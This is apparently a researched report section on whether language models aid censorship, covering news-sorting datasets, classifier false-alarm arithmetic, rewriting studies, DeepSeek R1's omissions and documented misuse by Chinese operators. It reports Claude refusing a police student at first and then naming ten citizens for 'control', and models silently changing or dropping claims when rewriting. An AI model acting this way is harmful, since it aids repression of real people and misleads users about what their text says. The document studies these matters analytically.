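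The categories are based on an article's topic. Its accuracy and its attitude to the government seem to make no difference. The military material includes both a cheerful bulletin about Chinese and Indian soldiers on their shared border and a warning that an increasingly militaristic North Korea, backed by Russia, had made its region a powder keg. The sorting was also inconsistent, with stories about officials sentenced for corruption appearing under two headings. This could still be good enough for a monitoring service, whose clients want to know what people are reading about. The task needs a model that understands Chinese news, and careful handling of sensitive topics contributes almost nothing to it.

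Nobody has established who made the collection. China Media Project links the server to Baidu but could not confirm that Baidu was the source, and it does not know whether a company or a regulator drew up the categories. Its researchers pasted the instruction and an article into Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's, and got a category back, which shows that the instruction works but not which model its makers used. It is also not known whether the makers trained a classifier on the labels, which would be label distillation, or only used them to sort articles. Some of the articles have since disappeared from the web, but no evidence connects their removal to the labels.

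Press accounts went further. China Media Project wrote that the data "strongly suggests" Baidu is automating the work of tens of thousands of human reviewers, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the source is unconfirmed. Sorting news by subject is also only a small part of the reviewers' job, which includes deciding whether posts stay up. Global Voices discussed the collection alongside Chinese chatbots that learn to censor their own answers, but there is no sign that anyone used it to train a chatbot. It also quoted Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that a model trained on such instructions would make state control of information more efficient. That prediction is sensible, but the dataset does not show that it has come true.

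The collection shows that somebody had prepared to use a language model to sort Chinese news in bulk for the monitoring industry, according to political priorities, which makes it likely that others have done the same. At least one documented operation scored news by political sensitivity.

### Rare posts and false alarms

Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts, and a censor wants to find 10,000 of them, or 0.1%. A classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990,000. It therefore produces 9,500 correct flags and 99,900 false ones, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct.

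Let *b* be the share of posts that are targets, *c* the share of targets the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other posts it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{cb}{cb + f(1-b)}$$

When targets are this rare, *f* matters much more than *c*. Even if a classifier caught every target, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the figure to about 49%.

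| False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9,500 | 699,300 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 999 | 90.5% |

Chu and colleagues measured the 7% rate for gpt-oss-safeguard on Taiwanese prompts, using Llama Guard's policy. In Yue and Vance's study of news comments, Haiku's rate was nearly 19%. Neither study tested how well a model finds a censor's targets, but both figures suggest that 1% is a hard standard to meet for a model that nobody has adapted to the task.

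Test scores can hide the problem. In Chu and colleagues' test of their adapted classifier, TWGuard, 99% of its flags were correct, but one in five of the test prompts was unsafe. If only one in a thousand were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of its flags would be correct. That estimate is uncertain because TWGuard's false-alarm rate of 0.2% is based on a single false alarm among 532 harmless prompts.

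Still, a classifier whose flags are wrong nine times out of ten can save a great deal of work. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds per post, reading all 10 million would take nearly 7,000 eight-hour shifts, while checking the 109,400 flags from the first example would take 76. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, checking the flags would take 14. A platform could also pass the flags to a slower and better model. If that model kept 90% of the hits and 5% of the false alarms from the first example, 8,550 hits and 4,995 false alarms would remain, so about 63% of the flags left would be correct. These speeds and rates are invented, and the last calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if one learned from the other.

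A censor might delete every flagged post without checking any of them. In the first example, this would remove about ten and a half harmless posts for each target. If missing one target would harm the platform more than ten or eleven wrongful deletions would, the platform is better off deleting every flagged post, which also saves the reviewers' wages.

Few moderators could accept that. Their users know the published rules and can complain or leave when a harmless post disappears. Chu and colleagues, who work for a Taiwanese telecoms company, say from experience that false alarms annoy users and raise maintenance costs. A Chinese platform also wants to keep its users, but it is legally liable for the posts it misses. The person whose post was removed may never find out why, and uncertainty about the limits can make other people more cautious.

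This tolerance depends on what the censor wants the labels for. False alarms matter little when the result is a deleted comment that few people would have read. They matter much more in public opinion monitoring, because officials will soon ignore a warning system that is wrong nine times out of ten. Chatbot developers have to limit false alarms too, since China's standard also penalises models that refuse too many acceptable questions.

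### Jokes, slang and new rules

The arithmetic treats the targets as fixed, but a censor's targets can change within hours. In September 2025 a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Nathan Law (2026) reports in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that discussion of the number 150 surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it, and that one WeChat user found his joke about immortality never reached the colleague he had sent it to.

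A classifier trained on the previous month's labels would not have learned to block that joke. A keyword list can block "150 years old" as soon as someone adds it. A policy-following classifier needs only a new sentence in its policy and might also catch rewordings, so it is most useful to a censor for new content like this.

It is less certain how well such models cope with unfamiliar policies. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and paired each with three policies, averaging about 20 rules per policy. In the simplest policies, each rule stood alone. The second set added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest set rewrote everything using invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54% of cases with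 the simplest policies, 35% with the second set and 13% with the hardest.

These figures understate what a censor could do, because a single mistake about one rule counts as a failure, while a censor who only wants to delete posts just needs to know whether any rule was broken. Real instructions also tend to use familiar words. Still, the steep fall suggests that a model may not apply a complicated new policy correctly even if it can read it.

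Coded language also makes a censor's classifier harder to train. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, draws on academic work about an "authoritarian data problem", in which people who expect punishment censor themselves or use puns and euphemisms, so a repressive state collects fewer clear examples of dissent for training. Foreign posts only partly fill the gap because people outside China write about politics differently. Labels from a foreign model would also fill it only partly if the model recognised little of the slang. The shortage is probably less severe for a large platform, which has access to the posts it deletes and employs people who understand the coded language.

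A capable model given a rule against mocking the leader's age could recognise a joke it had never seen, so Law goes too far when he writes that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". But Chu and colleagues' study of Llama Guard gives his general point some support. The filter missed 58 of 133 unsafe Taiwanese prompts. About 69% of those misses were mock questions, a habit of Taiwanese internet slang in which the writer pretends to ask for information while insulting someone. Other misses involved Taiwanese Hokkien words written in Chinese characters. Training on local examples fixed most of the problem, so the weakness came largely from gaps in the filter's earlier training data.

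A classifier can miss satire even when every word is familiar. "Thanks to Deputy Mayor Petrie, Mill Lane has the cleanest cars in the province" reads as praise to anyone who doesn't know about the water main. CoPE's test scores don't measure performance on such cases, because its makers left out rules about intent. According to Law, human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases. He advises Chinese people who post on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect their wordplay as training data.

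## Can rewriting and softening produce censored text?

A request to soften a text can lead to at least three different operations, and only two of them remove information. Take an invented complaint from the town of Wendle, which flooded in the spring:

> The council got 4 million in flood relief in March. It's September and 40 families from Quay Street are still sleeping in the school gym. The repair contract went to Mayor Lund's cousin, who hasn't laid a single brick. They're all shameless crooks. Come to the council meeting on Tuesday and ask where the money went.

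One kind of rewrite changes the tone and keeps the claims:

> The council received 4 million in flood relief in March. It is now September, and 40 families from Quay Street are still living in the school gym. The repair contract went to Mayor Lund's cousin, who has not started work. This is very disappointing. Please come to the council meeting on Tuesday and ask how the council spent the money.

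Another removes some claims and blurs others:

> Some families are still waiting to return home after the flood, and repairs have taken longer than expected. Residents would welcome more information about the relief fund.

The last replaces the subject with a safer one:

> Since the flood, teachers and volunteers have served hot meals in the school gym every evening. Wendle can be proud of its community spirit.

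| Fact in the complaint | Tone changed | Claims removed or blurred | Subject replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council received 4 million in March | Kept | Blurred ("the relief fund") | Lost |
| 40 families still live in the gym in September | Kept | Blurred ("some families") | Lost, though the gym appears |
| The contract went to the mayor's cousin | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| The cousin has not started work | Kept | Blurred ("longer than expected") | Lost |
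| Residents can question the council on Tuesday | Kept | Lost | Lost |

Every sentence in the last two versions could be true, so a reader would need the original to see what had gone.

It is not always clear whether the first operation removes only an insult or also a claim. "Shameless crooks" is an insult, but it may also be an accusation of theft. If the author meant it literally, the polite version has dropped that accusation.

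### What models change without being asked

*What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a model softens text by default. GPT-4o-mini was told to paraphrase 23,347 sentences from the web, three times each, with no guidance on style. The sentences contained expressions from a list of 599 collected from dictionaries, with an emphasis on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic slurs. The model refused in only 232 of 70,041 cases.

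Ten language experts then sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four classes, without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. The classes were formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4).

| Class of the original | Average shift after paraphrasing | Share that stayed in the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 | 87% |
| Informal | −0.38 | 52% |
| Derogatory | −0.87 | 38% |
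| Taboo | −1.7 | 16% |

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a taboo sentence can only stay taboo or move down. But the downward shifts were much larger than the upward one, so the model seems to have softened the text. The experiment had no human paraphrasers, so it is hard to know how unusual this is. A person might also replace the slur, since it is often the most obvious word to change.

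The experts judged how offensive each sentence was but did not check whether the paraphrases kept the facts. In one published example, the original is a question about the risk of catching HIV that addresses the reader with a homophobic slur. All three paraphrases drop the slur and keep the question. On this evidence, GPT-4o-mini would probably remove "shameless crooks" from the Wendle complaint, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the mention of the mayor's cousin.

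GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, released in July 2024. Tests on newer models have used different kinds of text and don't show uniform softening. For *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories. When he asked them to improve the stories, contractions such as "can't" fell by 31%, but words expressing emotion rose by 14%. Simply asking them to "rewrite" had much the same effect. The rewrites mostly kept the general meaning, averaging between 0.84 and 0.90 on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1 and random pairs scored 0.22.

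Two smaller changes matter more for a complaint. The rewrites used fewer causal words, such as "because", and more abstract nouns, such as "situation". "Families are in the gym because the contractor hasn't started" could become "the housing situation remains difficult", which blurs the claim. Van Nuenen counted words but did not check whether the stories lost their explanations. An instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the overall changes by about a third, but the rewrites still used fewer causal words.

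Models can also alter an argument when the user wants only a light edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks of such cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, reversed the point by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the student's conclusion that America was not ready. The models had also received an expert's advice on improving each essay, which may have encouraged some changes of content. As in van Nuenen's test, emotional language increased, both positive and negative.

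The same researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on the model than among those without access. Using the model may have made essays less opinionated, but participants chose how much to use it, so people with no strong view may have relied on it most.

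### When the instruction is to keep every fact

The best evidence on rewriting comes from complaints much like Wendle's. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles that varied with the supposed writer's age, education, income and home area. Priest instructed the models to preserve every fact. Two other models then compared a sample of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites with the originals and listed any differences that could change the outcome of the complaint.

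Claude Opus 5.5 found such a difference in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but only 1.8% were flagged by both. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but most rewrites seem to have kept the facts. Priest also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite texts in a plain, neutral and polite style, which is close to what most people mean by softening. Of those, 6.5% were flagged by at least one auditor and 0.2% by both.

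The flagged changes mostly involved amounts, events, people or organisations, the certainty of a claim, and who was responsible. An official would most like to see certainty and responsibility blurred, for example by changing "Lund's cousin got the contract" to "there may have been concerns about the contract". But the results don't indicate that the changes favoured the companies, and careless rewriting could produce them as easily as caution.

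Omission is more likely when the task calls for a shorter text, because the model has to leave something out. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) had models translate and summarise some of the most disturbing passages in Swiss criminal rulings. AI judges flagged outputs that deliberately softened or left out explicit details. For Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, they flagged 0.2% of translations and 12.3% of summaries. The figure for summaries is uncertain, since the judges often disagreed about whether a summary was sanitised or merely short. But the researchers also read outputs themselves and found that the model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence.

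Refusals and warnings, which are easier to notice, were also common in this test. Llama refused about 7% of the tasks, and Google's Gemma 4 added a content warning to more than a quarter of its translations.

Models may shorten a text even in ordinary rewriting. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that models shortened the arguments they rewrote by roughly 5% to 37% on average, except in one collection, where the texts grew longer. Cutting a rambling post by a third may not remove any of its claims, but the Wendle complaint has few unnecessary words.

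### How detoxification research measures meaning

Detoxification is the research field closest to this kind of rewriting. Its aim is to turn abusive text into civil text that reads naturally and still carries the same message. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, describe the usual way of scoring the result:

$$J = \text{civility} \times \text{similarity} \times \text{fluency}$$

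Each part runs from 0 to 1. A toxicity classifier supplies the first score. For the second, a model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Researchers average *J* over all the test sentences.

Multiplying the scores matters, as Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, explains by way of the alternative. Many systems add the scores, and a sum lets a high mark for civility make up for a lost meaning. Suppose civility counts for 55% of the total, meaning for 30% and fluency for 15%. The version about Wendle's community spirit might score 1 for civility, 0.1 for meaning and 1 for fluency, for a total of 0.73. A faithful version that kept the word "crooks" might score 0.5, 0.95 and 1, for a total of 0.71. The sum prefers the version that changed the subject. Multiplication gives 0.10 against about 0.48, so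 the faithful version wins easily. (The weights are Wang's and the scores are invented.)

Wang's remedy is to reject any rewrite whose meaning score falls below 0.72 before comparing the rest. His system also has instructions to protect names, factual relations, negation, degrees of certainty and requested actions. In the Wendle complaint, the instructions would cover Lund, the family connection, the word "hasn't" and the invitation to Tuesday's meeting. The system generates three candidate rewrites, and in 157 of 276 choices it picked the one that changed only the offensive words, so removing abuse usually doesn't require changing much else.

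A similarity score is still a crude test for missing facts, because it gives one number for the whole text instead of checking each claim. Removing a single name may barely change the score. Protasov and colleagues compared automatic scores with native speakers' judgements in nine languages, and the older combined score matched those judgements least closely in all nine.

They also proposed a similarity measure that gives 40% of its weight to the original text and 60% to a model answer written by a person. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) reports that a 2025 detoxification contest used the same weights. This weighting makes sense for removing insults, where a good rewrite should differ from the original. But if the person who wrote the model answer had left out the mayor's cousin, a system that did the same would gain marks for preserving the meaning. In five of the nine languages,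 though, similarity to the original alone agreed best with human judgement.

Another common check looks for contradictions. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that rewrites sensational text in milder words, with instructions to keep all facts, names and numbers. The paper measures similarity and how often the rewrite contradicts the original. The contradiction measure would catch "the contractor finished in June", but it would pass the blurred Wendle complaint, which contradicts nothing. To catch an omission, a checker has to look for each of the original's claims in the rewrite.

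A system can at least alert users when the meaning has changed. *DetoxLLM* (2024) presents a rewriting tool that displays a warning when it cannot make a text civil without changing its meaning.

The detoxification instruction in *Text Detoxification* (2025) comes close to censorship by listing "politically sensitive material", alongside insults and threats, as toxic content for a model to remove. It also requires the model to preserve the writer's viewpoint, which conflicts with the first demand when the text is a political complaint. If the model counts the accusation against Lund as politically sensitive, it can't remove the accusation and still preserve the writer's viewpoint.

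### What DeepSeek's answers left out

The examples so far start with an existing text, but a chatbot can also write a censored text from scratch. Qiu and colleagues' audit of DeepSeek-R1 provides evidence of what such answers omit, because R1 prints its reasoning before its answer.

Researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics as social issues. The topics came from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. For comparison, they also asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. R1 gave no answer on 12 of the sensitive topics. On another 72, or about 11%, its answer left out every keyword in the question. Neither happened with the comparison topics.

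These 72 answers most closely match the third operation, replacing the subject. They were most common on the legal system, politics and history, and more common for specific events than for general themes. Many of the questions concerned criticism of the leadership or calls for collective action, which censors on Chinese social media have also looked for.

To find subtler omissions, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had it write the answer that the reasoning seemed to lead to. They listed words that V3 used and R1 did not. These included "fact", "policy" and "transparency" for specific events, and "government", "leader" and "data" for general themes. R1 also used "innovation" and "enhance" more on general themes. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

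This second comparison is weaker evidence. Two models given the same notes will use different words even without any censorship, and V3 may also leave things out. A word count also can't show which claims disappeared. An answer might include the claim that an official was secretive without using the word "transparency", or contain every keyword in the question but no accusation. The 72 cases are more convincing because the whole subject went missing, although a keyword count could misjudge some of those too.

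DeepSeek developed R1 under Chinese rules that penalise political content, so R1's answers are poor evidence of what careful handling does in general. But they show that a fluent model can replace a subject regularly enough for an audit to detect the substitution.

### From softened language to censored text

Models may be able to supply censored text, but the fact that they soften language doesn't establish this, even if censors want softer language. Softening an insult leaves the reader with the same facts. A censor who wants to protect Lund needs to remove any mention of the cousin and the meeting, and can probably leave in the word "crooks".

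A model's default rewrites would be poor training data for that censor. If someone collected 10,000 of them and the rate of changed facts was the higher of Priest's two figures, more than 8,800 would still contain every important fact. A student model trained on the collection would mostly learn to make the wording more polite. The remaining rewrites would not help much either, because their errors would affect different facts in different texts, while the censor needs the same kinds of claim removed every time.

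So a censor usually has to ask the model to leave a claim out. None of these studies measured how reliably a model does this, but summarising a text without one of its points is a simple task for a current model, so there is little reason to doubt that it can. Anthropic reported requests for "censorship-safe alternatives", which suggests that somebody has tried something similar. When the request is explicit, though, the omission comes from the model's ability to follow instructions. Its training on sensitive topics contributes the calm wording, and might hinder the censor if the model refuses or adds a note about what it has left out.

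The link with careful handling is stronger when the request is vague, such as asking for a "more constructive" version of the Wendle complaint, because the model then relies on its own defaults. The decline in causal words and the rise in abstract ones suggest that those defaults could favour blurring. Testing political complaints under such instructions and counting the claims that survive would settle the matter, but none of these studies did so.

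### People who soften their own words

A resident of Wendle might want the blurred version too. If she could lose her job or get a visit from the police for accusing the mayor, she may publish the facts about the families and leave out the cousin. She might also drop the invitation to Tuesday's meeting, because on a Chinese site that could keep the rest of the post from being deleted. A model makes this self-censorship quicker.

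Rewriting may also help hide who wrote a text. Van Nuenen tested whether features of style, such as letter patterns and word length, could be used to match each rewritten story to its original among 300 candidates. The matches were correct for 14% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1% of Gemini's, compared with about 0.3% for guessing.

That protection is weaker than it sounds, because the test didn't account for what the stories were about, which the police would consider. If only one family on Quay Street has complained about the cousin before, changing the style will not hide them, and an account registered under a real name identifies the author. Using a company's chatbot may also leave a copy of the original complaint on its servers. A model running on the resident's own computer would avoid that risk.

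The resident's version and the censor's may be identical word for word, but she chose the omissions in hers, knows what they were, and can publish the full complaint later or pass it to a journalist. Protasov and colleagues similarly think detoxification tools should offer suggestions and leave the final choice to the user. If Lund's office rewrites her post before anyone else sees it, she loses that choice, and her neighbours don't learn that she had more to say.

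## What do the documented cases show?

Only one publicly reported case involves harvesting a model's outputs to help with censorship. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most of the requests concerned coding, reasoning and similar skills, but in some, DeepSeek asked for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as those about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. In the other documented cases, people working for governments or selling to them used a model directly, mostly to sort news, write reports or plan surveillance.

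### What DeepSeek asked Claude for

Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek, about 1% of the total. DeepSeek also used them to collect examples of step-by-step reasoning and have Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. Anthropic did not disclose how many exchanges concerned politics, so the number could be a few hundred or tens of thousands.

Anthropic is more certain about who sent the requests than about why. It attributes them to DeepSeek with high confidence, based on internet addresses, technical infrastructure and the data attached to each request, which it says led to specific researchers at the laboratory. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic says only that DeepSeek "likely" wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. A model's developer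 can see requests and replies, but not what a customer does with the replies afterwards.

It is also unclear what Claude produced. If a user asks why the police detained a particular lawyer, a safer alternative could be another question, such as how the Chinese legal profession works, or a bland answer about the rule of law. Either might help train a chatbot to change the subject. Anthropic published no examples of Claude's exchanges and did not say whether Claude refused any of the requests, so readers cannot judge how useful the replies were.

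DeepSeek doesn't seem to have answered the accusation in public. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader one in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek and five other companies, none of which responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run *Global Times*. This response didn't address the censorship requests.

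The advisory gives some support to the claim that DeepSeek harvested outputs from American models, but none to the claim about censorship. In their summary, the agencies say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, "specialized optimizations, and domain-specific functions". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds question answering and creative and occupational writing, but nothing political. The agencies also say that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", though The Next Web points out that this doesn't mean the government directed them. DeepSeek would have had its own reason to collect political material, because Chinese law makes it responsible for what its chatbot says.

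### Whether 150,000 exchanges could matter

Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, doubted that DeepSeek had gained much. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter essay, he argued that 150,000 samples were "only scratching the surface" of a serious training experiment and would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model. He called the political requests "minor stuff" and thought a small team had probably done the distillation without much of the company knowing.

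Assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Lambert estimated that the other two companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 to 4 billion. For comparison, Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens for one stage of training Olmo 3, an open model. He also warned that training a model on text from a stronger one sometimes makes it worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

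Lambert's argument is convincing about DeepSeek's general ability, which he set out to assess, but less convincing about a narrow behavior, such as changing the subject when asked about a dissident. Chu and colleagues needed only about 16,000 examples to adapt a safety filter to Taiwanese usage, and DeepSeek would have had nearly that many if a tenth of its exchanges had been political. A filter is simpler than a chatbot, but Interconnects argues that a little data from a leading model can also bring large gains when a company has no established training process of its own.

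DeepSeek probably already had a model that avoided political topics. When Qiu and colleagues audited its R1 model in 2025, R1 left the subject of some sensitive questions out of its answers. Claude's replies may have been an easy way to refine or extend this behavior, but there's little reason to think that DeepSeek depended on them.

Anthropic later reported far larger campaigns. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It attributes over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the February figure. Anthropic describes these campaigns as targeting reasoning, coding, data analysis and "agentic" work, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks. It does not mention political content. This doesn't prove there was none, but Anthropic had good reason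 to mention any it found, since censorship would have made the accusation more damaging. Censorship seems more likely to have been a side project for one company than a main purpose of the harvesting.

DeepSeek and Moonshot may have acquired some political material by accident. According to Anthropic, they secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and collected exchanges for training. In one case, the customers were engineers who were building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau and believed they were using DeepSeek. Anything such customers asked about could have ended up in a training set, though Claude's ordinary answers on political topics would have needed rewriting first.

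### Scoring and rewording the news

The September cases also include a China-based operation that used Claude to do the work of a monitoring office. Anthropic calls it GTG-14022, where GTG stands for "generative threat group", its term for groups it catches misusing its models. The operation processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, drawn from Weibo, X, YouTube, Telegram and Facebook. The operators told Claude to act as a senior public opinion analyst serving the Chinese government. Claude scored each item by political sensitivity and put it into a briefing for officials. Some briefings recommended action by particular ministries, or enforcement measures that only a state could take.

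Claude also reworded the material according to fixed rules. It changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations". An official who read the briefing could still learn what a foreign newspaper had reported, though the briefing was worded to present the report as hostile. If Mayor Lund's office blurred the complaint from the residents of Wendle, the residents would lose the facts. The two kinds of rewriting serve different purposes, since officials need to know what critics are saying even when the public isn't allowed to.

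The operators set the terminology themselves, so Claude's default softening of harsh language probably contributed little. They mainly gained cheap labour for routine work. Anthropic says the operation displayed no novel capabilities, and one person could read 30 articles in a working day. In a related case, GTG-14020, a single operator used Claude to compile files on religious leaders and Chinese diaspora figures, work that had apparently once needed a team of analysts. That operator's prompts also imposed official vocabulary, including "evil cult" for the Falun Gong movement.

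Anthropic believes with medium confidence that GTG-14022 was a contractor with government clients rather than a state body, which would fit the public opinion monitoring industry. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone kept Claude's scores to train a classifier. At 15 to 30 articles a day, a year would produce roughly 5,500 to 11,000 scored articles. That might be enough to adapt an existing classifier, but the briefings seem to have been the product.

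Another case in the September collection comes closer to harvesting, although its purpose was surveillance. GTG-54009 was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Anthropic links it to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The operators gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's demographic group, location and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each. They also had Claude write posts in the voices of supporters and opponents of the Iranian government.

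Anthropic thinks the invented posts were meant for fake accounts. But in its list of technical evidence, it also mentions a "synthetic training corpus" and the operators' own classifier, without explaining how the two were connected. If Claude's labels or posts helped to train that classifier, this would be a second case of harvesting, aimed at finding a government's opponents rather than deleting what they write. Anthropic stopped the operation at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the later stages of surveillance had reached real targets.

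### Uneven refusals

GTG-14021 covers three uses of Claude that Anthropic connects to local police and state security bodies in China. In one, a city's cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online sentiment, search a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents. In another, a state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on overseas dissidents and human rights groups, then turned the procedure into a manual.

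The third user, a student at a police academy, asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included stopping them from presenting petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews and closely monitoring their movements and communications.

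Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". Besides the case in which Claude refused at first and then complied, Anthropic found one in which Claude complied across many sessions and nothing stopped it. This is some of the most credible evidence in the collection, because a company gains little by announcing that its product helped the police draw up a list of people to suppress. It also shows that a single refusal proves little, since a company that counted only the first exchange with the student would have recorded a success.

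OpenAI's cases also include refusals, and their effect is similarly hard to judge. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group that asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. This response resembles the partial answers that safe-completion training rewards. The omission may have denied the users something useful, or they may have found the missing information elsewhere. Their vocabulary suggested a connection with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

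The same document describes another group, probably staff of a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. They asked ChatGPT to write insults aimed at Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", a dissident whose X account publishes protest footage and censored news from China. ChatGPT refused.

### Help with designing monitoring tools

Some users wanted help writing documents for surveillance projects. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse*, first published in October 2025, describes a user who asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan six platforms, including X, Facebook and YouTube, for what the user called extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said it was for a government client.

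Another user, whom OpenAI thought was probably connected to a government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by certain people linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from China's Xinjiang region. The proposal did not define who counted as high-risk.

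ChatGPT did not carry out the monitoring in either case, and OpenAI could not verify that a Chinese government body had used either tool. Writing a sales proposal doesn't draw on a model's careful handling of sensitive topics. These cases are better evidence of what the monitoring industry wants to build than of what language models contribute to that industry.

A third user asked for daily summaries of news relevant to China, including stories about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, which was closer to the work of GTG-14022. OpenAI compares this to using a search engine. It found no sign that an institution had adopted ChatGPT on a large scale, and it calls its findings a "limited snapshot".

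### Turning a platform's rules against its users

A government that can't order a foreign platform to delete a post can try to get the platform's moderators to delete it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the fullest account of this. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who used ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to these reports, the operations had 300 staff in the user's province alone and used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, to harass critics in China and abroad.

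One target was Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government with about 11,000 followers on X. The user claimed that operators had posted abusive replies to Hui, provoked him into arguing and then filed thousands of reports accusing him of breaking X's rules. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts resembling his, so that people searching for him would find an impostor. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed the reports. But in late November 2025 it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that accounts with his name and picture appeared in search results instead of the real one.

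This tactic exploits careful handling without copying or even using the platform's model. If Hui did answer insults with insults, a classifier that read only his replies could correctly find that they broke the rules. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve the problem, because the platform would need to consider who started the argument and whether the people reporting Hui were acting together.

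In other cases, the operators appear to have faked the offence. The user suggested that some reports included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. According to a Chinese security official quoted by the user, operators also forged US county court papers and sent them to a social media platform to try to get content removed. The official said they had not followed through, but that the attempt showed potential.

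ChatGPT played a small part, editing the status reports, while the operations seem to have relied on human staff and locally run AI models. In October 2025, the user had also asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked it to edit a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

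The reports may exaggerate, because an official describing a campaign to superiors has reason to make it sound successful. The user's own figures show limited engagement. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. Hui's account was restricted but still active at the end of November. Other effects are harder to measure. According to some of the status reports, dissidents posted less after months of harassment.

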